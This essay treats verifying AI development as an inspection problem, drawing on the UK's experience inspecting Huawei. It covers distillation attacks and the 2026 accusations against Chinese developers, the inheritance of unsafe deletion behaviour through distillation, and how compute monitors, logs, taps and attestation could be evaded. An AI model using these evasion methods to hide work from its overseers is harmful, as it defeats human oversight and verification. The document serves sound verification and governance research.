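The motive behind a flaw may not matter much for a network's safety. Gorbachev's point that states judge a weapon by its capabilities also applies to flaws, because an attacker who knows about an accidental flaw can use it as easily as a deliberate one. Motive matters more for predicting what the supplier will do next. IT World Canada noted that the board, as usual, had not addressed the allegation that a Chinese national security law could oblige Huawei to help the country's intelligence agencies. Reading the code could not have settled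 this, because it concerned orders the Chinese government might give in the future.

### Inspections overtaken by updates

Software changes after it has been inspected, usually because the supplier changes it, whereas a missile stage that has passed the scanner at Votkinsk stays the same length.

In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for only four British operators. Huawei claimed that all five versions came from one worldwide product line. The board had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on anything inspectors in other countries had learned. Inspectors can often save time by reading only what has changed since the last version, but this did not help much with Huawei because its patches altered a significant proportion of the product.

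The centre could not have kept up just by working faster. In 2019, its staff of about 40 completed 42 product evaluations while also checking builds and writing special reports. They relied on automated tools to scan products that were too big for people to read in full. The centre was meeting its target of examining every relevant product at least once every two years, but a supplier can release many updates in that time.

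Freezing the software after an inspection would not be safe either, because updates also repair the flaws that inspectors find. In 2019 the centre discovered critical vulnerabilities in equipment that connects customers to fixed broadband networks. Huawei fixed them within the agreed time, but the repair added a command that could switch off the product's additional layers of protection. The board saw this as a complete lack of security awareness. If the inspectors had approved the repair based on their earlier work, they would have missed a major new problem.

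Some known flaws took years to repair, and the networks remained unsafe in the meantime. Many Huawei circuit boards used an old operating system in which all programs shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could expose the rest. The system's maker was due to end normal support in 2020. Work on the networks began 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem, and engineers often had to visit the equipment in person. By the end of 2020 they had updated or replaced about half of the affected boards, another 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported life, and a quarter still had to be dealt with, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

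Reproducible builds would ease part of this burden, since inspectors could quickly check that each update came from the code they had received. They would still have to read the changes, and an operator would have to wait for that review before installing the update. If the update were an urgent repair, the operator would have to either leave the network open to attack during the review or trust the supplier and install it at once.

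### Britain's decision to exclude Huawei

In January 2020 the British government still intended to manage the risk. It set out restrictions for suppliers it considered high-risk, and made continued work at Banbury a condition for using Huawei. In July it announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributes the change to the NCSC's technical review of new American sanctions.

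The sanctions changed the equipment the centre had to inspect. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, Huawei began replacing American components with parts from elsewhere. The centre's decade of experience with Huawei's equipment was of limited use for products with different chips, so it expected to need more effort and more hardware expertise to be equally confident in them. When the United States tightened its rules in May 2020, the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some products.

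The blacklist had also covered the centre, because it was part of Huawei's British company, and this delayed some of its purchases of testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list. Measures aimed at a host can also affect inspectors who work inside its organisation, even when an ally of the inspectors' government imposes them.

This was probably not the whole reason for the exclusion. If changed components had been the only problem, Britain could have banned the modified equipment and kept the older models, which its inspectors knew well. It proposed something like this for full-fibre broadband, where operators would be unable to install equipment whose supply chain or manufacture had changed because of the sanctions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Consults on Plans to Restrict Huawei’s Involvement in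 Telecoms Networks*. In 5G, operators had to remove all Huawei equipment. Huawei blamed political pressure. The timing suggests that the American rules prompted the decision, but by then the government had been receiving poor reports about Huawei's engineering for two years.

The board called the discovery of so many problems a sign that the arrangement was working, and in 2021 it still considered the centre essential for managing the remaining equipment. That is reasonable if a government inspects code to learn how much it knows. Huawei, though, had presumably hoped that opening its code would persuade Britain to keep buying its equipment.

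### The removal in 2026

The plan became legally binding in 2022, when the government served notices on 35 network operators, as the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) records. The deadline for 5G is still the end of 2027. Outsiders will find it difficult to tell how far the operators have got. In March 2026, somebody asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, whether the four biggest mobile companies had met each stage. Ofcom replied on 28 April, in *Freedom of Information request* (2026), that it did not hold that information. It explained that it collects information on the operators' progress and reports to the minister, who decides whether they have complied. It gave no figure for the equipment removed, and warned that national security exemptions might apply to future requests.

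The public now has less information about the risks in Huawei's equipment than it did when the board published annual reports. A committee of NCSC and industry experts no longer examines those risks, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The responsible department has replaced the committee with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

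Removing a supplier avoids the problem of inspecting its code, but the cost is in dispute. The European Union is considering a similar requirement to remove high-risk suppliers within three years. In a study commissioned by seven European operator groups, GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of an industry association, estimated that replacing Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would cost operators €30–40 billion. The European Commission had estimated €10–13 billion, but only for mobile networks. The consultancy Strand Consult rejects the higher figure and argues that operators can replace much of the equipment during normal upgrades. It claims that Britain's removal went smoothly and cost much less than operators had predicted, according to Telepolis.pl's *Miliardy na wymianę chińskiego sprzętu. Operatorzy i analitycy spierają się o koszty*. Outsiders can't easily check that claim without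 published figures on the British removal.

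## What makes an AI model harder to inspect safely than a machine?

The engineers at Banbury had trouble matching Huawei's source code to its products, but people had written that code in a form others could read. An AI model contains fairly little code of this kind. Most of what it does depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody chooses one by one or labels with a purpose.

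Drexler's four levels of knowledge don't fit a model well. His plastic box couldn't fly because it had no wings, but a file of weights has no such visible clues to what the model can't do. A model that can break into computers may be the same size and format as one that can't. An inspector can learn some of what a model can do by running it, much as a demonstration shows that a telephone works. To learn what the model is, the inspector would examine the weights and the code that runs them. Knowing how to make it means knowing how to gather the data, run the training and fix it when it goes wrong, which takes tacit knowledge as well as a lot of computers.

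### Weights as a working copy

An inspector can trace a telephone's circuits and then return the telephone, but an inspector who leaves with all of a model's weights has the model itself. With suitable computers, the inspector's government could run as many copies as it liked and train them further, for instance to stop them from refusing dangerous requests. It still could not train a comparable model from scratch, and it would fall behind when the host built a better one. Drexler's ladder has no level for having a device without knowing how to make it.

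Inspecting a machine rarely gives the inspector a copy of it. American inspectors at Votkinsk looked inside missile canisters for years without acquiring a missile. Engineers at Banbury did rebuild working copies of Huawei's programs, but Huawei sold such programs to its customers anyway. Many AI developers, by contrast, sell only the model's answers and keep the weights on computers they control. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that US companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from theft by hackers and insiders.

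A host could let an inspector examine the weights on the host's own computers, with technical controls to prevent anyone from copying them elsewhere. That would protect the weights, but a rival can also learn from a model's answers.

### How distillation works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes distillation as a process in which one model learns another's knowledge and abilities by training on its outputs. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the one that learns is the student. A typical procedure goes like this:

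1. The student's developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the responses, including the teacher's reasoning if the teacher shows any.
3. It throws out bad responses, such as wrong answers or code that doesn't run.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved responses, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
5. It tests the student and collects more examples of whatever the student still does badly.

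In the fourth step, the student sees the prompt *x* and the beginning of the teacher's response, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to reduce the total

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ₊₁ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ, *x*; *θ*),

where *y*ₜ₊₁ is the token that the teacher actually produced next. If the student gave that token a probability of 10 per cent, it adds 2.3 to the total. If training raises the probability to 60 per cent, it adds only 0.5.

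You can train a new model on a record of another model's behaviour, whereas watching someone use a telephone doesn't help you build one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, training a "student" on the answers of a "teacher" to make a smaller and cheaper version. The student never receives the teacher's weights, but it learns different weights that give similar answers on similar tasks.

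Researchers have also used a public interface to extract part of a model (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing part of a production language model*, 2024, cited in *DistillGuard*, 2026, an evaluation of defences against distillation). Since then, providers have hidden their models' full reasoning or replaced it with a shorter summary (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, *The Distillation Game*, 2026). They do this because a model trained on another model's outputs usually learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone.

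### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers for some of them.

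| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Per day, DeepSeek's count was more than three times Moonshot's. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports a lower figure that Anthropic gave for Alibaba earlier in the year, 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two Alibaba figures don't necessarily conflict, since the later count covers almost two more months and Anthropic put Alibaba's peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

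The American government made similar accusations on 8 September in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot too, having found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to the company, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

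China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. It said that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry has a point about the practice. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly", according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. But the American complaint also concerns fake accounts, stolen credentials and customers' private conversations, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address. Moonshot has denied developing its models by distillation.

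Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions and described the kinds of evidence behind them, such as network addresses and account records, but nobody has independently published the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has campaigned for limits on chip exports to China. Its evidence may still be good, but its figures include exchanges that served other purposes. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model, and saved at least some of them for training.

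### How much ability the student gains

Controlled experiments show that ability passes from a teacher model to a student model, although the amount varies widely. Allouah and colleagues trained student models on the summaries that leading commercial models show in place of their full reasoning. The students gained some ability even without any attempt to pick out the most useful examples. The researchers concluded that developers shouldn't assume summaries alone remove the risk of distillation.

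*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student model with 9 billion weights that trained with advice from a teacher model whose internals the experimenters could not see. The student scored 59.8 on the main test when working without the teacher. A version that learned from its own successes instead of the teacher's advice scored about 8 points lower, at 52.1. On a test of computer tasks, the student came within 0.3 points of a model with 35 billion weights.

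More capable student models may gain less from distillation. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), one method raised the score of a student with 0.6 billion weights by 4.3 points on difficult mathematics problems. It did not improve the score of a student with 4 billion weights, which had started at only 48 per cent and so had plenty of room to improve, and it lowered the score of one with 8 billion by a point. On programming tasks, the gain shrank from 3.7 points for the smallest student to 0.6 for the largest. All these students are far smaller than the leading Chinese models, and other methods may scale better.

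The experiments therefore can't show how much Alibaba or Moonshot gained. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, citing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the Reuters investigation, adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

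The models' writing provides some independent evidence. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to guess which company's model had written a story, news article or opinion piece. The guessers usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for OpenAI's GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. The Qwen result fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that Alibaba ran the largest campaign against Claude, but those exchanges concerned reasoning and software, so they might have left little trace in a short story. Similar style shows at most that text passed from one company to another, because a model can pick up another model's phrases without acquiring its skill.

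An inspector would collect far fewer responses than the companies in Anthropic's table, but might not need many. In a 2024 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started with about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. A thorough inspection could easily include 5,000 questions, and they would focus on the abilities the host least wants to spread. The host could keep the answers and give the inspector only scores, but then the inspector would have to trust the scoring.

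Defences against distillation can also interfere with an inspection. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests aimed at one narrow ability, and a systematic test would look much the same. The host would have to exempt the inspector from these defences, and would then have no protection if the inspector were collecting training data.

Another defence changes the model's responses so that they make worse training material. Allouah and colleagues analyse this as a game in which the host may change responses only within a limit that keeps them useful to customers, while the rival may concentrate on the most instructive ones. The rival's best strategy is to multiply the importance of each response by *e*^(*ηv*), where *v* estimates how much the response would help the student and *η* sets how selective the rival is. Against leading defences, students trained this way scored roughly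 50 per cent higher, in relative terms, than students trained on all responses equally. Earlier tests did not account for this selection, so they overstated how well the defences worked.

If the host alters the model's responses to protect it, the inspector faces the same problem as at Banbury. The inspector would be testing a defended version of the model while the host might be using another one internally.

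### What developers know about their own models

A machine's builders normally know more about it than any inspector. Soviet engineers knew which missile was in each canister at Votkinsk, and the inspectors only needed reliable evidence of it. AI developers know how to train a model but can't fully say what it has learned. Drexler had the reverse case in mind, in which someone knows what a system does but not how to build it.

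The same training procedure can produce quite different behaviour. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model with a tendency to delete things. In one set of three runs, with 8 billion weights in each model, the students showed this tendency 35.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 1.2 per cent without the teacher's influence. But the rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent across the runs, which started from different random seeds. Even a developer who knew every detail of the procedure would have had to test each student to find out how often it deleted things.

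Models also have abilities that their developers probably never intended. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The model named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them without a list of candidates or web access. It apparently recognised people whose other writing it had seen in training. An inspector checking for a list of known dangers could easily have missed this ability.

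Interpretability research tries to find out what a model has learned by examining its internals. Researchers can identify patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a particular city or an error in code. They can sometimes trace how a few of these patterns combine to produce an answer, and test the explanation by altering one pattern and seeing whether the answer changes. However, such explanations usually cover only part of what the model does with a particular prompt. Drexler's inspectors would most want to know whether a model lacks some ability, and no current method lets a developer certify this from a large model's weights.

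Asking the model to explain itself is easier but less reliable. Desai and colleagues had models judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and give their reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as evidence that it was too old for an AI to have written. The researchers then changed every year to 2026 in 190 texts that contained dates. Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its 190 verdicts on who had written the prose, and at most four on who had supplied the ideas, no more than when they asked again without changing the texts. The dates it cited apparently seldom decided its answers.

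The reasoning that a model writes out before answering might still help an inspector, for instance by revealing a plan to deceive. But rivals also want this reasoning so they can train their own models on it, so developers hide it. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, and Anthropic encrypts the original. This makes the model harder to copy, but it also denies inspectors some of the best evidence about how the model reaches its answers.

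Inspectors who have a model's weights may still be unable to tell how it was trained. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any government or competitor can examine them indefinitely. Anonymous sources claim that Moonshot trained the model largely on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but IBTimes UK notes that the claim is unverified. To settle it, someone would need to see the training data or the records of the accounts that collected it.

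### What an inspector could ask for

Training data would be good evidence of what a developer tried to teach a model, but the model may have learned something else. The student model learned the deletion habit "subliminally", from training examples that did not openly show it, so an inspector who read them could have approved them all. The data may also contain other people's secrets. Anthropic reports that the conversations Xiaomi used for distillation included names, contact details and company information from hundreds of users.

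Logs of computing work, which record what jobs ran on which chips and for how long, contain much less information about how to build a model. They would also reveal little about what a model can do, but inspectors could use them to detect a large undeclared training run, provided that the logs were complete and had not been falsified.

| What the inspector asks for | What it would show | What it would give away |
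|---|---|---|
| Outputs | What the model does on the questions asked, but not everything it could do | Material for distillation, especially if the outputs include reasoning |
| Weights | Exactly which model it is, and more about its behaviour than outputs alone, as far as interpretability allows | A working copy of the model, if the weights leave the host's control |
| Code | How the model runs and how the developer trains it, but little about what it has learned | Training methods, which are a large part of the know-how |
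| Training data | What the developer tried to teach, and possibly whether it used another company's outputs | Expensive material for training a rival model, and private information |
| Logs of computing work | How much computing the developer used and when, and possibly an undeclared training run | The rough size and cost of the model, and the pace of the developer's research |

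## How could a rival check how an AI model was trained and used without receiving it?

Suppose a host tells a rival that a data centre ran no training above the agreed limit. The rival wants evidence, and the host wants to keep its weights, code and training data to itself. Drexler would have let inspectors see production steps, but an AI model's production steps are calculations, which nobody can watch directly. Inspectors can, however, count the specialised chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses, and training a leading model takes thousands of those chips and a lot of electricity.

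No international agreement sets such a limit yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations (individual steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban another run of that size.

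An inspector can convert this limit into chips and days. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take one chip about 29,000 days, or a thousand chips 29 days. The run would use nearly 10 per cent of the chips' time over a 30-day month in a data centre with 10,000 chips, and about 1 per cent in one with 100,000. To rule out a violation, the inspector would have to account for over 90 per cent of the chips' time in the first data centre and over 99 per cent in the second.

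The claim also covers only one building, while the limit applies to a model, so a host could spread a forbidden run over several data centres that each stay under the limit. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), warns that better distributed training methods could let several groups of about 5,000 chips work on one model, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites too.

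### Counting chips

The simplest method is for inspectors to visit the data centre, count its chips, and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start doing this immediately. The count gives an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done, but the inspectors have to trust that the host has shown them every chip. The visit also reveals the site's size and anything else the inspectors notice while they are there.

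For a small site, a chip count may be enough, as the tape measure was at Magna. A site with 100 chips would need more than nine months to reach the limit, so an inspector who knew it had opened in the spring could accept the claim that autumn without learning anything about the host's models.

Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. The time a chip took to respond would show roughly how far away it was. This requires no visit, but each chip has to prove its identity with a secret key. If the host extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place while the chip worked somewhere else.

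A big data centre is more like an enrichment plant, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Most governments would presumably want to keep allowing inference (running a finished model to answer questions). Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between a site's chips to make it bad at large-scale training. In a large training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, whereas chips used for text inference send much less data. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips, but only a slow connection to the outside.

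This would show inspectors something the site cannot do, which is the lowest level on Drexler's ladder, and they would not need to read any code. The slow connection would not stop one group of chips from training a model by itself, though. At the speed assumed above, 128 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 226 days.

Inspectors could interrupt a secret training run by wiping the chips' memory. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya describes how an inspector could fill all the memory with random data and then ask the host to return randomly chosen parts of it by a deadline. A host that had secretly kept a half-trained model would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of chips would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the storage drives. Monthly wipes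 would prevent a group of 128 chips from building up 226 days of training, unless the host smuggled out a copy before each wipe.

### Measuring power use

When many chips train one model, they usually work in step. Each processes its share of the data, then they combine their results and start again, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts over time, which makes it harder to detect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks it as it drifts.

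In tests on simulated readings from a meter for a whole data centre, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the host made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This was close to the best any test could have done with the same data, and the meter needed to take only two readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the training, and only one worked. In that one, the host varied the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm was hard to follow. At its most extreme, this hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Varying the work didn't slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. In small training experiments, the host needed 93 to 267 per cent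 more computing to get an equally good model.

Testing over a day instead of five minutes also makes false alarms rare enough to tolerate. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest data centre. A daily test with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about one every three years. These results are promising, but they come from simulations, and a government trying to hide a training run might find a method the simulations didn't cover.

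Inspectors could get more detail by measuring each chip. Chips already report their own power use and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used such reports to recognise training with 98 per cent accuracy, according to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). But the host's software reads those reports and could falsify them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes using the inspector's own probe to measure the current flowing into one chip. The experimenters recorded 1,610 samples of work, including 680 in which the operator tried to deceive the inspector.

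An inspector can't collect examples of every possible deception, so *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* proposes a test that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. The host could undermine the test by secretly training a model while the inspector records examples of the declared work, because the test would then treat that training as normal.

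Power use is also an imprecise measure of computing, partly because a chip can do more operations with the same electricity if it uses less precise numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an index of how much hidden work could escape a meter. The index stays at about 1 when the inspector has a meter, the host's declarations and the ability to repeat declared work, but no other sensors on site. It falls to 0.34 with additional on-site readings, and to about 0.07 if the inspector can also assume that the hidden work resembles one of two kinds measured in the experiments. That assumption is weak, because a host hiding work would have a strong reason to choose a different kind.

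The readings can also reveal know-how. Researchers have used physical signals like these to recover an AI model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and even its weights, as *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* points out. A slow meter on the whole building presumably reveals much less than a fast probe on one chip. A host that had to accept the probe would want an information barrier, like those designed for warheads, to reduce the probe's readings to a yes or no.

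### Logs and recomputation

The host could also keep a log of everything its chips do. It would divide the work into segments, such as an hour of training on one group of chips, and for each segment record the program, the data, the starting weights and the result. It would give the inspector only a hash of each record, so that the host couldn't change the record later without detection. If the host included a random number in each record before hashing it, the inspector couldn't work out the contents by guessing.

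Inspectors can check a segment of training by recomputation. They load the weights recorded at the start, repeat the declared steps with the declared data, and compare the result with the weights recorded at the end. They need to do this for only a small sample of segments.

Suppose the host carried out a forbidden run in the data centre with 100,000 chips and disguised it in the log, so that about 1 per cent of the segments are false. The chance that 300 randomly chosen segments are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so checking 300 will reveal at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time. The odds of detection are almost the same whether the log contains 100,000 segments or ten million. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, where the same run would take up nearly 10 per cent of the log, about 30 checks would give similar odds. But if only 0.1 per cent of the segments were false,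 300 checks would find a false one just 26 per cent of the time.

All of these figures assume that the forbidden work is somewhere in the log. If the host trained the model on chips that the log lists as idle, or on chips it never declared, the inspector could check all ten million segments in the log and find that every one is true.

The inspector therefore has to compare the log with the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The host shows what its chips were doing most of the time and argues that the remaining hours are too few for a violation. A power meter helps because a chip that is supposed to be idle should draw little electricity.

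The host could still exaggerate how long its honest work took. If it logs ten hours for a job that took nine, repeating the job will still give the right answer, and the host will have gained an hour. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, doing this throughout the month would free about 30,000 days of chip time, slightly more than the forbidden run needs. To catch this, the inspector has to know how fast each job should run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

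Repeating a calculation on AI chips may also give slightly different numbers, because the chips round their results and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add things up. If inspectors accept small differences, the host can use that margin to hide extra work, but if they don't, they may accuse an honest host. A check that wrongly failed 1 per cent of honest segments would produce about three false alarms in 300.

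*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that inspectors can avoid this choice when they check inference. With modern software, repeating the work gives results identical to the last digit if the hardware, software, weights and division of work between chips are the same. The host must also record how many requests the chips were processing together, because this number changes from moment to moment and is needed to repeat the work exactly. The check then gives a simple pass or fail.

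### Network taps and a shared room

Recomputation requires the actual weights and data, so the inspector's government would receive the model if it did the work on its own computers. But if the host did the work alone, the inspector would have no reason to believe the result. The 1967 warhead test had the same problem with its laboratories, which the hosts controlled and could easily rig.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre for these calculations. The two sides would build, maintain and guard it together, and neither could read the data inside. Cankaya would put a smaller version, possibly just three racks of computers, inside the host's own facility so that confidential data never has to leave, even encrypted.

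In Cankaya's design, network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, record what enters and leaves each group of chips, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on the host to write an honest log. The taps run all the time, but the inspector examines only a sample afterwards.

1. A tap divides the traffic into pieces and computes a hash of each, without interpreting the contents.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the host and the inspector receive the same signal. The host computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
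3. The host stores the traffic, along with a description of the work that produced it.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching traffic to the computers in the sealed room.
5. At least three sets of computers check the hashes and repeat the work. The host trusts one set, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
6. If the computers all agree, a short result leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

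Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. They have to agree on the parts that split the signal or make it travel in only one direction, but these can be simple pieces of glass both can examine under a microscope. Kowitt and colleagues used large, ordinary components in their warhead detector for the same reason. Guards, cameras and spot checks would have to ensure that nobody rewired the system or ran a cable around a tap.

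The system can still leak a little information. One of the inspector's computers could deliberately give a wrong answer so that the absence of a result conveyed one bit, a single yes or no. Cankaya suggests agreeing on how many such faults to tolerate before treating them as suspicious. The limit would have to be low because the computers in the room handle weights and customers' data, and Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter.

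*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a tap on the main connection between a data centre and the outside world, where it could record questions going in and answers coming out. During training, however, most of the traffic passes between chips and might never reach that connection. Inspectors could also tap the internal cables, but these carry far more data, and engineers are still finding out whether they can tap them cheaply without disrupting the network. To check the claim about training, it may be easier to combine a tap on the outside connection with memory wipes, since the tap could detect the host trying to save a half-trained model elsewhere.

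### Confidential computing and attestation

With confidential computing, a chip keeps data in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The two sides could agree on a program that reads the host's logs and checks whether any training run exceeded the limit. The host would run it, and the inspector would receive only the answer and an attestation that the agreed program produced it.

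Inspectors can write a program that keeps and transmits only what the job requires, and the host can read the program beforehand to make sure. Lawfare compares this with sending people to look at a weapon. People notice things they didn't come to see and can remember them later, as the visitors to Collins's laser laboratories did.

If a host attests that it ran a secret program with a certain hash, the inspector learns that this program ran, but not what it did, such as whether it trained a model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation when the code is private. It describes one workaround, which is to have an AI model inside the protected area read the secret code and report on it.

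*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a scheme in which an AI auditor examines the host's files from inside the protected area and answers the inspector's questions only with "true" or "false". An inspector could reconstruct a program by asking enough questions, so the scheme limits the number of questions.

It is hard to say how many questions a rival should be allowed to ask. A thousand true-or-false answers contain at most a thousand bits of information, far too few to reconstruct billions of weights. But 20 answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so a rival who asked whether the host used a particular training method, and then about its settings, could learn a lot of know-how from a few well-chosen questions. Both sides would therefore need to approve the questions as well as the number. The auditor also has to be good at reading code. One version of the scheme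 sends harder problems to an outside company's model, which the host of a secret project would probably refuse.

Confidential computing also requires both sides to trust the chip and its manufacturer. China would have to trust chips designed by the American company NVIDIA, or the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon. Because they didn't add or move any circuits, the change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

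The technology is not ready for a large training run either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes NVIDIA's H100 as the most relevant current example, because the AI chip itself has the protection, but as better suited to checks on a single chip than to a run across a whole cluster. For inference, *Beyond Training* (2026) found only partial evidence of such a service from one vendor, and notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents one. It estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

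Even with perfect chips, an attestation covers only the work the host asks a chip to attest. To check the claim about the data centre, the inspector would need a statement from every chip covering the whole month, and would have to treat any gap as time the host might have used for training.

### Tamper-resistant hardware

A proposal called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would fill these gaps by putting a separate security processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the host had declared. It could also control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. A protective enclosure would surround both, and in some designs it would destroy the chip if anyone tried to break in.

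The processor would provide better evidence for the claim than a log, because it would be there whether or not the host declared anything. It could also prevent a violation, for instance by blocking any attempt to connect more than 128 chips. In principle, the inspector would learn only that each chip had followed the rules.

Both sides would have to trust the security processor and the enclosure. That may be easier than trusting an AI chip, since the processor doesn't have to be fast. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly manufacture such devices in older factories, which don't hold the industry's most sensitive secrets. Cankaya is more doubtful that two rivals can both trust the same electronics, noting that nuclear researchers spent three decades on the problem and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

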